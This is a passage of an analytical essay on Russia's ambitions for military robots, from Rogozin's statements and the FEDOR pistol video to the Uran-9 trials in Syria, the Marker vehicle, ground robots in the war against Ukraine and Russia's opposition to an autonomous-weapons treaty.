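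Grigoriev's deputy, Vitaly Davydov, said much the same in April 2020, almost two years after Rogozin left the government. *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia* (Atherton, 2020) quoted him as predicting that robotic "brothers" would gradually replace living fighters and act faster and more accurately.

### FEDOR, the rescue robot

Rogozin gave far more publicity to a humanoid robot that Russia had designed for rescue work. Android Technics, a Russian robot maker, and the Advanced Research Foundation began the project, called Rescuer, in 2014 for the Emergencies Ministry, which handles fires and disasters. The robot was first called Avatar, after the idea of an operator-controlled machine that Rogozin had promoted on television in January 2014. By October 2016 it was called FEDOR, short for "Final Experimental Demonstration Object Research", an awkward English phrase chosen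 to spell a Russian man's name.

The project was mainly about remote control. Android Technics' *Rescuer UCS-RS* gives the aim as developing "a technology for remote control of a robotic platform", with feedback from sensors. The operator wore a hard exoskeleton with sensors, motors and a head-mounted display, and the robot copied the operator's movements. The operator could also use a joystick or laptop, but with less precision. Yevgeny Dudorov, the company's executive director, said in *FEDOR* (New Defence Order. Strategy) that people need to feel the weight and surface of what they handle, which a joystick can hardly convey.

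In December 2016 the company's chief executive, Alexander Permyakov, told TASS that the robot had climbed stairs, got over building debris, unlocked a door, switched on a light, and used a car and a fire extinguisher. The developers had taken many of these tasks from the service instructions for the ministry's rescuers. The robot could also do the splits, which helped it past an obstacle in one test. Its hands still needed hundreds or perhaps thousands of hours of programming.

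Permyakov said FEDOR could act on its own only "within narrow scenarios". It could map a room in three dimensions, recognise an object, then carry out a preset series of actions, such as picking up a key and opening a lock. It could not yet learn by itself, though he expected later versions to do so.

Dudorov said the Emergencies Ministry was not ready for humanoid robots, so the company offered the results to the nuclear and space industries. Rogozin had already announced, in the week of the Tomsk meeting, that androids would pilot Federation, a new Russian spacecraft due to launch in 2021. FEDOR went to the International Space Station in 2019 aboard an older type of spacecraft. There, for safety, it worked in "avatar mode", copying a person on the station.

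### The pistol video

On 13 April 2017 Rogozin wrote on Twitter that a robot of the FEDOR platform had shown skill in shooting with both hands («Робот платформы F.E.D.O.R. показал навыки стрельбы с двух рук»). He added that work was continuing on its fine motor skills and decision-making algorithms («алгоритмами принятия решений»). *Terrifying robot trained to shoot using both hands is 'not a Terminator'* (International Business Times UK, 2017) reproduces the Russian text. The pictures and short video showed the robot firing a pair of pistols at a target board.

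Rogozin then explained why a rescue robot needed pistols. "Combat robotics is key to making intelligent machines," he wrote, as translated in The New Daily's *Russia has built a combat robot that shoots with both hands* (2017). He said the results would be useful in aviation and space, and that shooting practice taught machines to set priorities and make decisions instantly. His post in English concluded, "We are creating AI, not Terminator", as quoted in BGR's *Stay Calm, Citizens* (2017).

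One translation made the claim more alarming. In a TASS report carried by Army Recognition's *Russia continues test of advanced FEDOR robotic system* (2017), Rogozin was reported as saying that firing practice trained the robot "to prioritize targets rapidly". A robot that can rank targets is close to being able to choose them. But Rogozin's own English post, which is better evidence than a translation, mentions only teaching the robot "to set priorities", and The New Daily's translation doesn't mention targets either.

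The claim is doubtful. Four months earlier Permyakov had said that FEDOR could not learn by itself, so any improvement in its decisions would probably have come from programmers rewriting its software. A single target board also gives a robot very little to prioritise. It is unclear from the posts whether FEDOR aimed by itself or copied an operator in the suit. The video shows that the robot could hold and fire two pistols, but it is not evidence that FEDOR could decide whom to shoot.

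Rogozin undercut his own denial on 14 April, when he posted a longer video set to rousing film music and captioned «Русские боевые роботы - парни с железным характером», or "Russian combat robots are guys with an iron character". English-language papers reported that he had called them "fighting robots", a fair translation of *boyevye* ("combat"). Rogozin presented a machine built for rescuers as a fighter, a day after he had first shown it shooting.

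According to ITMO News, the news service of a St Petersburg university, FEDOR's manufacturer lost access to some foreign parts because of the shooting, although it had not presented the robot as a military device.

### The reception, and the doubts of Singer and Asaro

Western coverage was mostly jokes and alarm. BGR responded to Rogozin's denial by saying that Russia did seem to be creating a Terminator. Sulleyman (2017), in *Robot being trained to shoot guns is 'not a Terminator'*, noted that FEDOR had begun as a rescue robot but that engineers had also suggested military uses. HowStuffWorks' *Russian Gun-wielding Robot Totally 'Not a Terminator,' Says Russian Official* predicted that its uses would be mainly peaceful and reported that VICE had nicknamed it "Ivan the Terminator".

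VICE had used the name before the pistol video, for a humanoid military robot called Iron Man. The Advanced Research Foundation had also made that robot, which may have been an earlier version of FEDOR. Two American specialists told VICE that such machines would not change the military balance. Peter Singer, who studies military robots at the think tank New America, said Russian robots and drones were not as good as American ones and that Russia could not use them as effectively. They did give Russia abilities it had lacked a couple of years before. Peter Asaro, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said Russia was already widely thought able to overrun the Baltic states in a day, and that a "super sophisticated robot" would not change that.

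Both men worried more about who would use the machines. Singer thought they would suit operations that Russia wanted to deny, like those in Ukraine, where Russian soldiers without insignia had given themselves away by posting selfies. Asaro feared sales to dictators. He said Egyptian soldiers had refused to attack the crowds in Tahrir Square, but robots would obey such an order. Singer also raised the danger of exports in an interview quoted in Mediaite's *What Could Go Wrong?*. None of these dangers depends on the robot looking human, and most could arise with a remote-controlled machine.

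An earlier display supports their low opinion of humanoid fighters. In January 2015 Putin visited a weapons institute outside Moscow and watched a humanoid "combat robot" in camouflage drive an all-terrain vehicle. The Moscow Times reported that the robot carried no visible weapon, could move only at a crawl, and was of unclear use in combat.

### Rogozin's last months in office

In February 2018 Rogozin told the newspaper Kommersant that Putin had signed the new armament programme. He said it included robotics, combat and reconnaissance drones and precision ammunition, and drew on the testing of more than 200 types of weapons and equipment in Syria. He presented it as an answer to NATO's military build-up and to American plans for long-range precision weapons. A deputy defence minister had earlier put the cost of buying equipment at 19 trillion roubles ($325 billion), according to Sputnik's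 *Putin Signs New State Arms Program Focused on Cutting-Edge Weaponry* (2018). The remarks Sputnik reported do not show how much of this would go to robots or how autonomous the robots would be.

Rogozin left the government in May 2018, when Putin began a new presidential term with a new cabinet. He went on to run the space agency Roscosmos, and Yury Borisov, the deputy defence minister, took over responsibility for the defence industry.

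## What Russia fielded, and how analysts later judged the ambition

At a forum on 15 March 2018, two months before Rogozin left the government, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu was asked whether remote-controlled equipment would do the fighting in the near future, with soldiers reduced to pilots and coordinators. "Why near future? This is already a reality," he answered. He said the combat robots had nearly finished their state and army tests, and he hoped serial production would start that year.

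His claims about other machines were better supported. The forces' drone fleet had grown from 160 to almost 1,800 in a few years, and factories were already producing mine-clearing robots. A Defence Ministry colonel had also said that troops would receive Nerekhta, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). Nerekhta probably owed more to Rogozin than any other combat robot did. The Degtyarev factory, where he had announced a robotics laboratory in 2013, designed it with the Advanced Research Foundation, the fund he had sponsored.

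### The Uran-9 in Syria

The best known of the new machines was the Uran-9, a 12-tonne tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket flamethrowers. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the Uran-9's intended control range as three kilometres, or six for a team of vehicles.

The Defence Ministry tested it in Syria. In early April 2018, three weeks after Shoigu's remarks, A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at one of the ministry's own institutes, described the results to a conference in St Petersburg. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle from no more than 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

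Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that the vehicle's cannon stalled six times and failed outright once, and that the vehicle had to stop before firing because its weapons and sights were not stabilised. Its cameras could identify targets no more than two kilometres away, although Interfax had reported that it could destroy them at five.

Anisimov concluded that such machines would not be able to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he suggested using them against fixed, well-defended positions, preferably only once each, with other troops alongside and a repair crew nearby. Bendett accepted that a first combat trial might well reveal faults, but he thought so many at once pointed to a wider weakness in Russian combat robots. He added "if true" because he was relying on an account of a conference talk. But a ministry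 researcher had little reason to make a Russian weapon look worse than it was.

The Syrian trial suggests that Rogozin was right to call for "unkillable communication" years earlier, and that the industry had not achieved it. Lost links also give engineers a reason to want autonomy. Bendett wrote that Russian designers were already working on electronics to make the Uran-9 more autonomous, so that its operators could stay farther from the fighting.

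The army accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019 despite its faults, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. In April 2021 the chief of staff of the Ground Forces announced an experimental unit with 20 upgraded Uran-9s. Shephard Media's *Russia promotes Uran* reported that he did not say when the unit would become operational and that it was unclear how the army meant to use it.

### The 30 per cent target

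Robots were also supposed to make up 30 per cent of Russian weapons by 2025. The clearest source for this figure is a 2017 article in a Russian army journal by S. Popov, probably the Sergei Popov who headed the Defence Ministry's robotics centre. As Thomas summarises the article, Popov expected robots to reach that share of the army's weaponry and equipment, which is a weaker commitment than a procurement order.

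Russian writers gave the same number for the United States. Sergei Makarenko wrote in 2016 that the American armed forces expected robots to make up 30 per cent of their combat vehicles by 2030, according to *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021). Army Recognition reported that a Russian weekly, the Military-Industrial Courier, put the share at 30 per cent of US ground forces by 2025. Russian planners may have copied what they took to be an American goal, or writers may simply have repeated a round number from earlier articles.

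Very little connects Rogozin with the 30 per cent target. He had called robots a priority of the state armament programme, but there is no good evidence that he set a percentage. Defense Update, a military news site, reported, apparently in 2015, that the Military-Industrial Commission had approved a programme with this goal for the next ten years. The report cited no document and did not mention Rogozin, and by then Putin chaired the commission. The site also counted remote-controlled platforms towards the 30 per cent, so a programme could have met the goal without any autonomous weapons.

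According to Re: Russia, the RAND study *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* (Marcinek and Han, 2023) judged that Russia could reach 30 per cent only on paper. It found that official documents often used terms such as "robotic systems" and "artificial intelligence" for formerly manual equipment that now had some automation. Russian researchers complained that robots broke down often, did their tasks less well than crewed machines and cost too much to buy in bulk. Up to 80 per cent of the components came from abroad, which left the programme exposed to the sanctions of 2022.

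### Rhetoric, journals and motives

In 2014, the argument that Russia wanted autonomous weapons was based largely on one sentence from Rogozin and an announcement about missile bases. By 2021, analysts could draw on test results, exercises and a large body of Russian military writing.

In Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, Bendett said that officials and manufacturers routinely described the Uran-9 as able to drive to a human-designated target and destroy it, but that all the public evidence from its tests showed an operator steering it. He said every Russian ground robot and drone worked under constant human supervision. He called talk of autonomy "mostly rhetoric and future projections", though he did not think Russia was building useless robots for show.

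Bendett found two positions in the Defence Ministry's statements. Officials said repeatedly that a person must make the final decision to strike, but the ministry and its institutes also discussed full autonomy as almost inevitable. Several projects aimed to build a robot that would find its own way to a target and then wait for a person's approval to fire. Removing that approval step would make such a robot fully autonomous. The ministry was more cautious about nuclear warning systems. Bendett reported a Russian concern that an AI system might launch weapons after analysing "dry facts", without an operator's experience. Rogozin had voiced much the same fear at Tomsk in 2016, so his view on this was probably close to the military's.

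Allik and colleagues, writing for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, concluded that Russia was preparing seriously for robotic warfare and would tolerate failures, and they warned against dismissing the programme as a "Potemkin village". A failed trial like the Uran-9's is therefore weaker evidence against the ambition than it looks. They drew on exercises, military journals and speeches by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, who in March 2018 listed robotic weapons among the features of future wars. Estonia borders Russia and has reason to assume the worst, but they did not claim that Russia had settled on full autonomy. They noted that Russian planners had never said precisely how much autonomy they wanted, and expected it to grow gradually and at different speeds for different tasks.

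Marcinek and Han went further, concluding from Russian scientific articles and official documents that the Russian military wanted robots to replace soldiers, while American planners wanted robots to support them. Russia's leaders might therefore endorse fully autonomous weapons if the technology allowed. The motive was partly economic, because cheap robots could make an opponent's expensive precision weapons a poor investment. The motive also resembled Rogozin's argument that Russia had too few people for its territory.

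Some of the military writing that Thomas surveyed supports the RAND conclusion. A. Kalistratov, for example, defined a military robot in 2017 as a device that "replaces a human in hostilities". But S. A. Sychev, who writes often on the subject, described formations that mixed robots with crewed vehicles. Such articles show what officers were considering, which may differ from what the General Staff had approved. The RAND finding about full autonomy is also conditional, and Russia was far from meeting the condition for ground vehicles.

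Anna Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, puts more weight on status and identity. It examines motives directed at audiences at home and abroad, including the wish to be seen as a great power. If she is right, a promise of robots can be useful to the leadership even when the robots do not work. Speeches like Rogozin's are more useful as evidence in her approach than in the others, though she studied the political and military leadership as a whole. More recent work has moved still further from individual speeches. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) studies Russia's policies, training, technology and partnerships.

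### Marker and Rogozin's return

Rogozin lost his post at the space agency in July 2022 and went to eastern Ukraine, where he led a group of military advisers called Tsar's Wolves. In January 2023 he announced that Marker, an experimental vehicle, would soon arrive to fight the American Abrams and German Leopard tanks that Western governments had promised Ukraine. The Advanced Research Foundation made Marker with Android Technics, the company that built FEDOR.

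According to Army Recognition, Rogozin said the combat version of Marker had an electronic catalogue of images that let it automatically recognise and attack Ukrainian equipment. This was a bolder claim than his known statements in office, but Marker's developers had planned for an operator to designate the target, and Rogozin may have left out the operator's role.

On 2 February he reported that four Markers had reached the Donbas, but his team was only "starting" to load target images, work out how the robots would fight as a group and fit anti-tank weapons, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023). Popular Science's *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool* remarked that Marker had gone from a research concept to a supposed wonder weapon. The Modern War Institute at West Point noted that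 Russian state media had been advertising it for about four years as proof of the country's advanced research.

SOFREP reported that Bendett did not expect Russia to send significant combat robots to Ukraine. More than a year later, he looked for signs of Marker in state media and on the pro-Russian Telegram channels that had advertised its arrival. In *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, Bendett (2024) found no visible follow-up to the trial, which a volunteer organisation had run instead of the army. He thought any tests had been held in secret, probably in a controlled setting, because a vehicle of Marker's size would have been an easy target for the small attack drones that were now widespread at the front.

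Rogozin has continued to work on unmanned systems. On 16 February 2026 he announced an expanded role for BARS-Sarmat, a special-purpose centre that would test new equipment and ways of using it for the Russian forces, according to 112.ua's *Russia's New Drone Units*. The previous autumn, Putin had ordered the creation of a separate unmanned systems branch. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) judged that the branch was almost certainly meant to centralise command and oversight. Rogozin's new work is closer to the battlefield than his work in government was, but he no longer supervises the defence industry.

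### Ground robots in the war against Ukraine

*Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2022), published shortly before the full-scale invasion, predicted that Russia would use many of the unmanned systems it had tested in Syria. This proved wrong for ground combat vehicles. By May 2024 Bendett had found no Uran-9 or Nerekhta in the fighting, and only one appearance by a Platforma-M, probably in a test. Russia used the Uran-6 mine-clearing robot, but only in areas it had already secured. The ministry had built very few combat robots before the war and tested them mostly in places where they were safe from enemy attack.

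Cheaper machines took their place. The most common is the Kuryer ("Courier"), a small tracked vehicle that volunteers began developing with backing from military bloggers. One of them, Boris Rozhin, said the basic vehicle cost about 1 million roubles ($11,000), compared with a reported 6 million for a Platforma-M. In the spring of 2024 a soldier described several Kuryers driving up to Ukrainian trenches and firing machine guns. Footage of what may have been the same attack showed Ukrainian drones destroying the vehicles.

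Production then grew. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said industry and volunteers had delivered several hundred ground robots in 2024 and that the army would receive significantly more in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, identified 32 models in 2026 and documented at least 20 types in combat. Private companies and public-private partnerships had largely displaced the old state arms plants.

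Rogozin's institutional legacy survives in this new industry through the Advanced Research Foundation, which he promoted in 2012. A pro-government volunteer organisation took up the Kuryer and connected its inventors with money from the foundation, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*. The same channel supported the Omich, another widely used vehicle. The foundation thus seems to have contributed more to the war through small workshops than through Marker.

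StateWatch estimated that ground robots carried only about 0.2 per cent of Russian military supplies. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026), internal Russian documents gave an average journey of three kilometres a week, which suggests that the robots worked in the rear. They mostly deliver supplies, evacuate the wounded and clear mines, though some take part in assaults. The Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly Edition 11* likewise found them largely confined to support behind the front line, while Ukraine was expanding its use of robots to attack.

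These sources are mostly Ukrainian and have an interest in Russian failure, but their account agrees with Bendett's findings and with a count of losses by Oryx, a group that checks photographs and videos. Oryx had recorded 69 destroyed Russian ground robots and 247 Ukrainian ones. Given the short journeys and the work in the rear, Russia's lower losses are more likely due to using fewer robots than to protecting them better.

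The weak point is still the radio link. Russian units steered robots through Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until it cut off their terminals in February 2026. They went back to radio, which hills block and Ukrainian jammers disrupt, and tried relay stations, escorting drones and fibre-optic cable. In a few cases a soldier climbed aboard and drove the robot himself, although Rogozin had promised to remove soldiers from the danger zone.

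StateWatch noted that fully autonomous systems had still not arrived, despite frequent references to artificial intelligence, according to UNITED24 Media. Bendett blamed the terrain, saying developers lacked the data to train software for a battlefield full of drones, mines and craters. Robotization advanced much faster in the air. Ukraine's commander-in-chief attributed up to 70 per cent of losses of weapons and equipment in the war to unmanned aircraft, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reported.

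### Opposition to a binding treaty

Russia has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. In August 2018, three months after Rogozin left the government, it joined the United States, Israel, South Korea and Australia in refusing to support negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States decide by consensus under the convention, so a few objectors can block a treaty. Supporters of new rules also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against. According to the Lieber Institute, Russia still opposed new rules in 2026.

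A government might oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons because it plans to build them or wants to keep the option open. It might also be concerned about status, since a state that sees itself as a great power may resent rules that others have drafted. Other states also opposed a treaty in 2018, so Russia's opposition is a poor guide to any specifically Russian plan. A ban on autonomous weapons might not restrict much of what Russia now uses on the ground, since it would not cover a remote-controlled Kuryer.
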